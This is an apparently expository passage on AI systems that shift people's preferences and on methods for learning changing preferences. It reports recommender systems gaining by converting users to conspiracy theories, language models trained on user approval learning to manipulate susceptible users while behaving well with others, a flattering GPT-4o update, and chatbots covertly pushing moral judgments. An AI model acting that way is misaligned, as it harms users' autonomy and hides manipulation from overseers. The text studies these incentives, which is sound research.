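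### How serving the first preferences locks them in

Judging everything by the preferences Bob had at the start works if he starts as ordinary Bob, because the system then leaves him alone. It can fail if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. Suppose he later loses interest by chance. Leaving him alone would now suit him, but the system still scores that at −100 and another conspiracy theory at 100, so it converts him back.

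This is preference lock-in, in which an AI system holds someone to preferences they would otherwise have left behind. It differs from failing to notice a change, since a system could notice Bob's new preference at once and still work against it. Relearning his preferences every month may not help either, because Bob, once converted, will ask for more of the same each time.

An AI system that serves a person's initial preferences can also cause the person to lose them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original evaluation.

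### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. The third column shows what each rule recommends when Bob starts in his ordinary state.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Treatment of Bob | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each moment | Converts him, given more than two steps | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
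| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping people develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
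| Constrained real-time reward | The person's own at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Forbids welcome influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's current one, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Chooses clickbait, and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Needs a moral judgment first, and can still push people away from the chosen preferences |
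| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, ParetoUD, picks an "unambiguously desirable" policy that no other such policy improves on. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every reward function the person could reach. ParetoUD blocks Bob's conversion, because showing him even one conspiracy theory scores 110 lower than leaving him alone under ordinary Bob's reward function. But it also gives every possible self a veto, so a language tutor whose pupil could come to hate the language might have to stay silent.

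The other objectives fail in related ways. Real-time and final reward count later evaluations however they came about, so the system gains by producing favourable ones. The initial, natural and privileged versions remove that gain, but a system pursuing a fixed goal can still change the person, as happens with Derek. Forbidding all influence prevents this, but it also rules out teaching and therapy, which are meant to change people.

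Several of the objectives also require knowing what would happen if the system did nothing, but a video site always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

Existing methods roughly resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks is close to real-time reward, since people click according to what they want at that moment. Training a chat assistant on comparisons is closer to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or persuaded them. Learning a reward model once and optimising for it over a long time resembles initial reward.

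No formula applied to the rewards alone can get every case right. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates the nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10; when energised, she rates them at 100 and −100. These rewards are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only rewards must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. The cases differ in how the change comes about and what it does to the person, and an engineer would have to include those differences in the model.

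### Changed beliefs, changed choices and changed preferences

The cognitive state, as Carroll and colleagues use the term, combines several things that can change separately. If Ana starts ordering more soup after getting an assistant, at least three explanations are possible.

| What changed | What the assistant did | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | Told Ana that the soup contains less salt than the sandwich | Give her accurate figures and see whether she switches back |
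| Only her choices | Put soup at the top of the menu | Shuffle the menu |
| A preference | Ordered her spicy soups for months, until she came to enjoy spice | See whether she still wants them with the same information and an ordinary menu |

These checks are imperfect, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that Ana's orders alone can't show which case applies, and Stigler and Becker would describe even the third case as a new skill at enjoying spice. But the distinction affects how to respond. If the assistant misinformed her about salt, correcting the mistake serves both the earlier Ana and the present one. If she has come to love spice, there is nothing to correct, and her earlier and present wishes conflict.

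Carroll and colleagues think that when a person's beliefs change, or when they have eaten enough, this should generally not count as a change in their reward function. Current methods for learning rewards don't separate these changes from changes in the reward function itself. Separating out beliefs would also require a rule that the system may not gain by making those beliefs less accurate.

### Recommender systems and training on user feedback

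In an earlier study (2022), Carroll and three colleagues simulated recommender systems with artificial users whose tastes changed with what they saw. Systems trained for long-term engagement had an incentive to shift those tastes, and a penalty on large shifts avoided this while keeping much of the engagement. These results depend on the simulation's assumption that tastes can change in this way, so they don't show how far real tastes change.

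Audits of real recommender systems often use automated accounts that follow every recommendation. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Veniamin Veselovsky and Robert West (2023) note that these accounts reach increasingly partisan or conspiratorial material, but records of real users suggest that most people who watch such material arrive by other routes. Their explanation, which they tested in a simulation, is that most people decline extreme items because they don't want them, and the system then recommends those items less. Automated accounts have no preferences that would lead them to decline an item, so they are a poor guide to what happens to people.

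Experiments on social media come closer to measuring an effect on people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a Facebook experiment in which altering the news feeds of 689,003 people changed the emotional tone of their posts, though only by about one word in a thousand. The paper also cites a trial in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

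That trial, by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, also found that people who had given up Facebook for four weeks used it much less afterwards. This is better evidence of a changed preference than most, because they were free to return. But broken habits could also explain the drop, as could learning that life without Facebook was pleasant. Participants gave up the whole platform, so the trial doesn't show what the recommendation algorithm contributed.

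Training chatbots on users' own ratings creates an incentive like the one in Bob's case. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users would have looked fine. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people excessively, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Both cases show training changing how a model treats people, but they don't show whether the people came to want different things.

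### Randomised studies of chatbots

A chatbot instructed to persuade can shift moral judgments for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly argued for a more lenient view if their rating was above the midpoint and a stricter one if it was below. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Twenty-six of the people it had pushed towards strictness on at least one case returned for the follow-up, and their average rating of those cases rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of cases discussed with a neutral chatbot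 hardly changed.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. The neutral cases are a weak check, though, because their ratings started at an average of about 5.5 and had little room to drift towards the middle. "Moral values" is also a strong term for what changed. Participants' views on how severely to punish the same actions moved little and inconsistently, so many of them may have accepted an argument about a particular manager without changing their broader values.

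Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured beliefs and later choices separately. They asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

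Most of the difference between the two groups came from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared. In particular, they rated human listeners as much less judgmental than they had expected. According to the published counts, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group (68 per cent) preferred an AI before the conversation, as did 258 of the 415 in the human group (62 per cent). By the end of the conversation, that share had risen by about 2 percentage points in the AI group and fallen by about 17 in the human group.

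The same paper reports stronger evidence of a shift in preference towards AI, from a 28-day study of 981 people run with OpenAI. The share who said they would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25 to 32 per cent overall. It rose from 32 to 43 per cent among people assigned to discuss personal topics each day, and went from 20 to 19 per cent among those assigned impersonal ones. The researchers assigned topics at random, so what people discussed probably caused the difference. However, the study had no comparison group that didn't use an AI, and it recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

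These people may not have changed what they wanted from a listener. In the five-minute experiments, participants came to think that AI was more supportive and less judgmental than they had believed. Someone who had always wanted a kind, non-judgmental listener may just have come to believe that AI could be one. Serving their new choice would then also serve their old preference, if the new belief is accurate.

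Flattery seems to affect how people feel about others more than how they spend their time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which some were assigned to an AI that affirmed their views and others to a neutral one. The first group's preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70, but spent about as much time with other people.

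In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which, and 55 per cent wanted to continue with the affirming one. A company that let users choose a style would therefore often give them the one that slightly lowered their satisfaction with their friends. This is a mild, realistic example of the problem with real-time reward.

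Other results show less influence than one might expect. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions. At the first session, they were less inclined to take advice from two kinds of personalised chatbot than from an ordinary one, by about 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Inclination to take advice then rose slightly over the sessions in all the groups.

In a November 2026 experiment with real money at stake, AI advice had no clear effect on how much people gave to charity. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who decided alone. Differences of this size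 could easily be due to chance. People still found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice.

The figures are compatible with AI advice lowering the average gift by as much as £10 or raising it by about £1, so they are stronger evidence against a large rise than against a fall. The average can also stay steady while individuals change, as in the panel surveys. Two people in the AI group cut their planned gifts by £96 and £73 after the conversation.

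The AI also put little pressure on anyone. It affirmed what the person was planning in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount to a real person, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as human advisers did. People influenced the model more than it influenced them. A chatbot trained or paid to raise donations might have had a different effect, as the moral persuasion study suggests.

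None of these studies tested whether people still evaluated the outcomes differently when they had the same information before and after. The studies are fairly good evidence that chatbots change beliefs and stated inclinations, but weak evidence that chatbots change preferences in the strict sense.

### Present wishes and earlier ones

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the case of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Some weeks later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Philosophers have argued over similar cases for decades.

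One answer is that the assistant should follow what Alice wants now. It is dealing with the present Alice, she will eat the burger, and adults are normally free to change their minds. Someone who wanted to be a poet at twenty but no longer does at forty has no reason to write poems for the sake of their younger self.

But a system that defers to present wishes has to accept them however they arose, even if it produced them itself. Bob, once converted, sincerely wants conspiracy theories. People in constrained circumstances can also adapt their preferences to what is available, a point of Amartya Sen's that Li (2026) notes in the research brief *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Alice made her first request because she expected to want a burger later. Ignoring that request prevents her from committing herself in advance, which people sensibly do when they put their savings out of reach.

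Parfit gave the classic case for counting an earlier self's preferences in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as someone else. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. She must either break her promise to the man she married or overrule the man in front of her. An AI assistant in her position could know perfectly what he wanted at both times and still not know which wishes to follow.

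### Weighing a person's different selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the problem as one of combining opinions. If $u_i(a)$ is the value that self $i$ gives to action $a$, the person should choose the action with the highest weighted total:

$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(a)$$

The weights $w_i$ cover past, present and future selves and needn't be equal. A future self who closely resembles the present one might count for more, and a past self might have a claim because it made sacrifices for a project that is now nearly finished. This weighting is attractive because it ignores no self's wishes entirely. It also explains why people save for pensions they don't yet want and keep some promises to themselves but not others. Several of the eight objectives are extreme versions of this weighting, with all the weight on the first self or all on the last.

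The result depends heavily on the weights, however, and the theory leaves people considerable freedom in setting them. If converted Bob has a weight of $w$ and ordinary Bob has a weight of $1-w$, each step of conspiracy theories scores $200w - 100$, and each step of leaving him alone scores $10 - 110w$. Conversion scores higher if $w$ is above about 0.35, so counting the two Bobs equally would favour it. A rule that gave no weight to a converted Bob who doesn't exist yet would also prevent a system from counting the gratitude Diana would feel later if she hasn't yet started to exercise.

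The formula also needs a common scale for the different selves. That assumption failed when subtracting 200 from converted Bob's rewards reversed the result. Pettigrew was writing for people making their own decisions, who can at least try to imagine both lives. An AI system that sets the weights and also influences which self comes about can make its own actions look good.

### What people would want on reflection

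In another tradition, the preferences that count are those a person would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly. The philosopher Richard Brandt described an ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) similarly proposed that AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

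This handles Bob and Diana better than any of the eight objectives can from the numbers alone. Bob's new preferences depend on falsehoods, so he would lose them if he had accurate information, whereas Diana probably knows that exercise does her good. It also matches how people treat their own mistakes. Someone about to drink a glass of petrol they believe is gin wants a drink, not petrol, so a friend who knocks the glass away is acting in line with what they want.

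The main problem is that the ideal judge is hypothetical. Carroll and colleagues point out that no one can put a real person into the required state, so a system would have to guess the judge's verdict, and could easily mistake its designers' opinions for the person's considered ones. Reflection may not lead to a single answer either. Alice might reach a different conclusion if she reads about heart disease before the joys of food than if she reads about them in the opposite order. The approach is most convincing for specific mistakes that the person would readily acknowledge, such as the salt in the soup, and least convincing where well-informed people still want different things.

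### Choices with no neutral standpoint

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be settled by consulting preferences. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand what such a life will be like for them, and living it will change what they care about. A woman who prefers a life without children may, if she has one, come to prefer being a parent. Each version of her could be well informed about her own life and glad of her choice. Asking which life she would prefer overall seems to require a third version of her who has neither set of preferences.

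One reply is that she can ask parents, or look up how satisfied they are. That helps predict how she will feel, but satisfied parents may be satisfied because parenthood changed them, just as converted Bob is satisfied. Paul suggests that people can reasonably choose instead based on whether they want to discover who they would become. It is much less clear that an AI system may make that choice for them.

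Such cases are probably rare among the things people ask of assistants, but they undermine the usual defence of gentle influence. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have discussed the idea that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. If the nudge changes the preferences people use to judge it, their approval afterwards may not count for much.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective, but that people still find acceptable ways to help friends whose preferences change. A friend of Alice's might tease her about her first request and then go with her for the burger, or suggest waiting until tomorrow. An assistant could do something similar by asking the person before acting.

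### Agreed norms for the system's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to their roles instead of with preferences. They want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on these standards. A tool for a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Their reasons include the fact that preferences change, but they also argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that a single number can't express values that someone is unwilling to trade against each other.

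Human professions already work this way to some extent. A doctor can refuse to lie about a test result without first working out which of a patient's selves is authoritative. Li gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, while both follow shared principles such as respect for autonomy. A system trained on their pooled preferences could lose these differences. In Bob's case, people might agree that a recommender system must not try to change anyone's political beliefs to increase viewing time. That norm would protect Bob whichever preferences he held at the time.

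Li observes that practitioners would need to find out which norms are appropriate, and that this puts a burden on communities, some of which are better organised to take part than others. She cites a study in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed rules for AI that differed from the developers'. The norms for assistants will also almost certainly include helping users with what they want, so an assistant that follows a norm of respecting Alice's autonomy still has to work out whether she was serious about the fast food.

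### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and ask what limits that influence should have. They keep the aim of improving well-being but allow only policies that meet five constraints. A system should not increase conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The person should endorse the outcome when looking back. The system should not change their preferences too much or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

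The constraint on beliefs rules out converting Bob, because that would make his beliefs less accurate, but it doesn't rule out nudging Diana. Requiring endorsement in retrospect wouldn't protect Bob by itself, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the person's preferences at the end, as the final reward objective does.

The limit on influence compares the person with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a tutoring system, a human tutor. If $\Delta(t)$ is the distance between the two expected sets of preferences at time $t$, the system must satisfy

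$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t$$

for some chosen limits $B$ and $\delta$. Suppose a cookery assistant raises Ana's liking for spicy food by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change lasts. The sum then grows by 0.05 every week, so a limit of 1 is reached after 20 weeks, even though nothing further has happened to her and she is pleased with the result. A workable version would have to let the limit grow with time or stop counting changes the person has accepted. Kanwal and Tran present their equations as a sketch and leave such choices open.

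Their proposal needs at least as much evidence about people as ordinary value learning does. They acknowledge that a system can't observe preferences or beliefs directly and must infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. To apply the limit on influence, the system must also estimate what the person would have wanted if it had acted differently, which no record of that person contains. The best available substitute is a comparison with similar people randomly assigned to a different system, as in the chatbot trials, but this gives an average for the group that may not be accurate for Bob.

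## Methods for handling exceptions

When someone first uses an assistant, it has little to go on except a group average, which may be wrong for that person. How fast the person's own choices should replace the average then matters, but no single speed is right, because a system that adapts quickly to an unusual person will also adapt quickly to an ordinary person's mistake.

### Exceptional people: other people's choices as a starting guess

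A hierarchical model assumes that each person has their own preference and that these preferences follow some distribution across people. It estimates the distribution and the individual preferences together. For a new user, the distribution serves as a *prior*, the estimate used before the person has made any choices. A tendency claim, such as "most people prefer A", fits this method well because the system can start with the estimate that a new user probably prefers A and revise it if the user's choices suggest otherwise.

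Suppose people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time on average, and let $p$ be one person's own chance of choosing A. A common prior for a quantity between 0 and 1 is the Beta distribution. Beta($m$, $n$) has a mean of $m/(m+n)$. Once someone has chosen A $x$ times and B $y$ times, the expected value of $p$ is

$$\frac{m + x}{m + n + x + y}$$

A Beta($m$, $n$) prior counts for as much as $m+n$ choices. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(0.8, 0.2) both have a mean of 0.8, but the first counts for ten choices and the second for only one. If a new user chooses B three times, the expected chance of A falls to 8/13, or 0.62, under Beta(8, 2) and to 0.8/4, or 0.20, under Beta(0.8, 0.2). An assistant that starts from Beta(8, 2) would recommend B only after the user had chosen it seven times in a row.

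The two priors represent different assumptions about how much people vary. Under Beta(8, 2), most people choose A between 60 and 95 per cent of the time. Under Beta(0.8, 0.2), most people choose the same option more than nine times in ten, roughly as in the divided office. With this wider prior, the assistant recognises an exceptional person sooner but overreacts to lapses. If an ordinary user's first choice is a mistaken B, the expected chance of A drops only to 0.73 under Beta(8, 2), but it drops to 0.40 under Beta(0.8, 0.2), which makes the assistant switch to B.

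The engineer should therefore estimate the spread from data, which takes more than one choice per person. If each person chooses once, both priors predict that 80 per cent will choose A. If each person chooses twice, Beta(8, 2) predicts that 71 per cent will make the same choice both times, and Beta(0.8, 0.2) predicts 84 per cent.

When a product is new and has no survey, *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets the prior from a language model. From a description of the choice and the user, the model estimates trade-offs, such as how many francs a woman who commutes between Swiss cities would pay to save an hour. A formula turns these estimates into starting reward weights, which the system updates as the user makes choices. On seven datasets, predictions made before the system had seen any choices were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than with an uninformative prior. By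 one measure of predictive quality, the model's prior was as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. On most datasets it did almost as well without any information about the user, so its benefit came mainly from the model's knowledge of what people in general want.

The language model was much worse at judging how far people differ. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the plausible ranges it gave about 16-fold before a user's choices could move the estimates enough, and they ended up setting the spread themselves. If preferences and errors follow bell curves, a prior that is 16 times too narrow takes 256 times as many choices to outweigh. If developers take both the average and the range from a language model, their system would probably be very slow to identify people with unusual preferences.

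A prior can also include links between preferences. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, learned such links from complete profiles of other users, then chose five questions for each new user and predicted the answers to the rest. The resulting responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a system that learned what to ask by reinforcement learning. The method is weakest for people with unusual combinations of preferences, such as detail without examples, because it predicts the answers to unasked questions from what similar people want. The test partly avoided this problem by leaving out preferences that fewer than three users held.

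At the other extreme, a developer can fit a separate reward model to each user. *FleetPilot* (2026) warns that estimates based on a few interactions are unstable and tend to pick up incidental features. A user who happened to prefer two short answers about cooking might get short answers about everything. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, reduce the problem by sharing most of the model between users and inferring only how much weight each user gives to a few qualities. The method also reports its uncertainty. In simulations, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true weights about 89 per cent of the time after either 10 or 25 comparisons. But the simulated users were drawn from the prior the method assumed. Exceptional people are rare under such a prior, so the average is weak evidence of how well the intervals work for them.

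When a system does not record who gave each judgment, developers can use distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. It predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests hidden context, and a developer can use it to avoid answers that some people would hate. For example, suppose 80 per cent of people value one answer at 10 and the rest value it at −20, while everyone values another at 3. The first answer has the higher average, 4, but a cautious rule would choose the second. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that the method does not track individual annotators. If half of all people like each of two answers, the method predicts the same ranges whether the same half likes both or each half likes a different one. A developer who wants to offer something for everyone needs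 to distinguish these cases.

### Lapses: modelling the error or repeating the question

An engineer who knows what kind of mistake people make can include it in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation by dividing the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$, 100 dollars now is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55. When the same choice is 30 days away, the 100 dollars is worth 3.2 and the 110 dollars, which comes a day later, is worth 3.4. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the day comes.

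One program calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit better. In one test, a walker ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three. On the other trip, the walker took a longer route to a vegetarian café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, because a detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

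The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Evans and colleagues compared it with the judgments of 50 people who saw the same trips, and 54 per cent of them chose the café, close to an even split. The method also finds only errors that someone has listed. When Evans and colleagues did not specify what the walker knew, both people and the program found several explanations for one route, including that the walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. If the engineer leaves out the true explanation, the program has to treat the behaviour as noise or as a preference.

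Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer can correct errors without a theory of what causes them. On the hardest kidney pairs, people gave their usual answer about 86 per cent of the time. If their departures from it were independent, the majority of three answers would match the usual one 95 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 98 per cent. Repetition is therefore an easy way to correct slips of attention, but it does not correct for temptation, since someone who gives in every evening will give the same answer every evening.

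Averaging can also hide a real exception. In the Friday office, a majority vote over the week always gives soup, which is wrong every Friday. Before averaging, an engineer should check when the odd answers occurred. Eight sandwiches in 40 lunches look like lapses if the dates are ignored, but all eight fell on a Friday. If the sandwiches had been scattered at random over the eight weeks, the chance of all eight falling on Fridays would be about one in 77 million.

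### Exceptional situations: adding context without fitting coincidences

Once an engineer has spotted the Friday pattern, the reward function can include it:

$$r(a, c) = \theta_a + \sum_k w_{a,k}\, c_k$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the usual reward for option $a$, each $c_k$ is 1 if condition $k$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_{a,k}$ is how much that condition changes the reward. For Ana, who prefers soup by 2 units in most situations and the sandwich by 2 units when a special condition holds, the fit would give soup a lead of 2 and a change of −4 under that condition. The model then recovers the full strength of both preferences, which pooling had hidden.

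The danger is that a condition may fit purely by chance. Suppose the software has ten of Ana's lunches and a list of conditions unrelated to her orders, each with a 50 per cent chance of holding on any given day. A single condition has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the soup days perfectly from the sandwich days. With 1,000 conditions on the list, which is not many for a phone that records location, weather, messages and sleep, the chance that at least one does so is 86 per cent. With 20 lunches and the same list, that chance falls to about 1 in 500.

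Combining conditions makes overfitting worse. Ten yes-or-no conditions define 1,024 situations, far more than the roughly 260 workday lunches Ana eats in a year. If the model treats every lunch as its own situation, it can fit all her past orders but can't predict new ones. The usual safeguard is to keep a condition only if it improves predictions of choices not used to fit the model. Engineers can also use a hierarchical prior, which keeps the estimated effect of a new condition small until several choices show that it matters.

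Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, used this safeguard on mice in a maze with 127 junctions and end points. They modelled the reward for being at place $s$ at time $t$ as a mixture of a few "goal maps":

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each map $u_k$ assigns a fixed reward to every place, and its weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ may change a little from one second to the next. The program alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights until neither changes much. Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 runs by thirsty mice and tested it on another 40. Predictions stopped improving much beyond two maps, one centred on the water spout and the other on the way home. Water was more rewarding than home for about the first six seconds of a run, and less rewarding after that. The model predicted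 the test runs far better than two methods with a single fixed reward function.

The test was easier because Ashwood and colleagues had first selected similar runs. The method also needs more than a hundred runs. Other researchers have modelled animals as switching between separate reward functions, as in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), or have let the reward depend on what the animal has recently done, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025).

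Ashwood and colleagues describe the mice's rewards as varying over time, but the mice went through much the same change on every run, so the number of seconds since entering the maze works like a recorded situation. A person who gives up meat usually does so once, so researchers cannot observe that change over many runs.

### Lasting changes: discounting old choices

The simplest way to follow a change that happens once is to give old choices less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount to the usual Bradley-Terry training objective. For comparisons in which people preferred answer $a_i$ to $a_i'$ at time $t_i$, training minimises

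$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\big(r(a_i) - r(a_i')\big)$$

where $T$ is the present, $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. In the switched office, a daily discount of 0.95 would put sandwiches ahead 14 days after the switch, instead of 81.

Son and colleagues tested discounting older labels on a language model whose training labels came from one reward model before a certain date and from another afterwards. When most labels differed between the two and the switch was recent, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 per cent. In another test, opinions drifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Accuracy was above 60 per cent with the discount and about 55 per cent without it. Adding the date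 to each prompt made little difference. When preferences were stable, discounting did not make results worse.

All of these changes were artificial, and in one set of experiments the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. In a simpler simulation, any value between 0.5 and 0.9 gave similar final accuracy, so the choice may not matter much when data are plentiful. In their theory, allowing for change increases the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard results for fixed preferences, where the error shrinks with the square root.

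Ana provides much less data than a training set. With a discount of 0.95, her record is never worth more than about 39 equally weighted orders, however many years it covers. With a discount of 0.7, it is worth fewer than six. The assistant would then detect a complete change in two days, but two lapses in a row would also mislead it. In the erratic office, the chance of lapses on both of any two consecutive days is 4 per cent.

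Discounting also weakens everything the system has learned at the same rate. If Ana stops liking soup, the system also becomes less certain that she wants to eat at noon and spend less than 12 euros. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that is meant to forget selectively. It picks one of several chatbot answers for a user and receives the user's rating of that answer only. It tracks how much evidence it has about different features of answers. When its prediction of a rating is off by more than its recent average error for that user, it lowers its confidence about the features of that answer and leaves the rest unchanged. This makes it more likely to try alternatives.

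A test of selective forgetting used ratings from PRISM and reversed those of half the users partway through. The answers the method picked averaged 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.601 for a version that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating and 0.542 for random choice. Systems that used only a recent window of data reached 0.560 at best, but they were weak baselines because even the largest window held only 1,000 interactions for about 1,500 users. With no reversals, selective forgetting lowered the average rating only slightly, from 0.684 to 0.681. When the ratings of three quarters of users were reversed, a model that never updated did worse than random choice.

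The test does not quite match the idea behind the method, because each affected user reversed every rating, whereas selective forgetting should help most when someone changes one preference and keeps the others. The trigger is also so sensitive that a single surprising rating sets it off, and it fired in about 40 per cent of interactions. Some people in PRISM scored the same answer very differently on different occasions, so many of those surprises were probably lapses rather than changes in preference.

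### Reacting fast without mistaking lapses for change

A system can instead keep its old estimate until it detects a *change point*, a moment when preferences shifted. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) reviews one family of methods, which compare the average of recent observations with an earlier average and declare a change when the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how quickly the system reacts and how often it is wrong.

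Suppose Ana prefers soup and orders it on 80 per cent of days, with lapses on the rest. If her preference changed to sandwiches, she would order them on 80 per cent of days. The assistant concludes that her preference has changed after she orders sandwiches a certain number of times in a row.

| Sandwiches in a row needed | False alarms in a year of 250 lunches | Average wait after a real change |
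|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 days |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.8 days |
| 4 | 0.3 | 7.2 days |
| 5 | 0.06 | 10.3 days |

Each extra sandwich order the system requires before concluding that the person's preference has changed cuts false alarms to a fifth but adds a few days of unwanted soup. For lunch, requiring three or four seems about right. The best number depends on how often people really change, how often they slip, and how much harm each error does. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue mathematically that no fixed rate of trying alternatives is best both for people whose preferences are stable and for people whose preferences have changed, because experiments are wasted on the first group but speed up recovery for the second.

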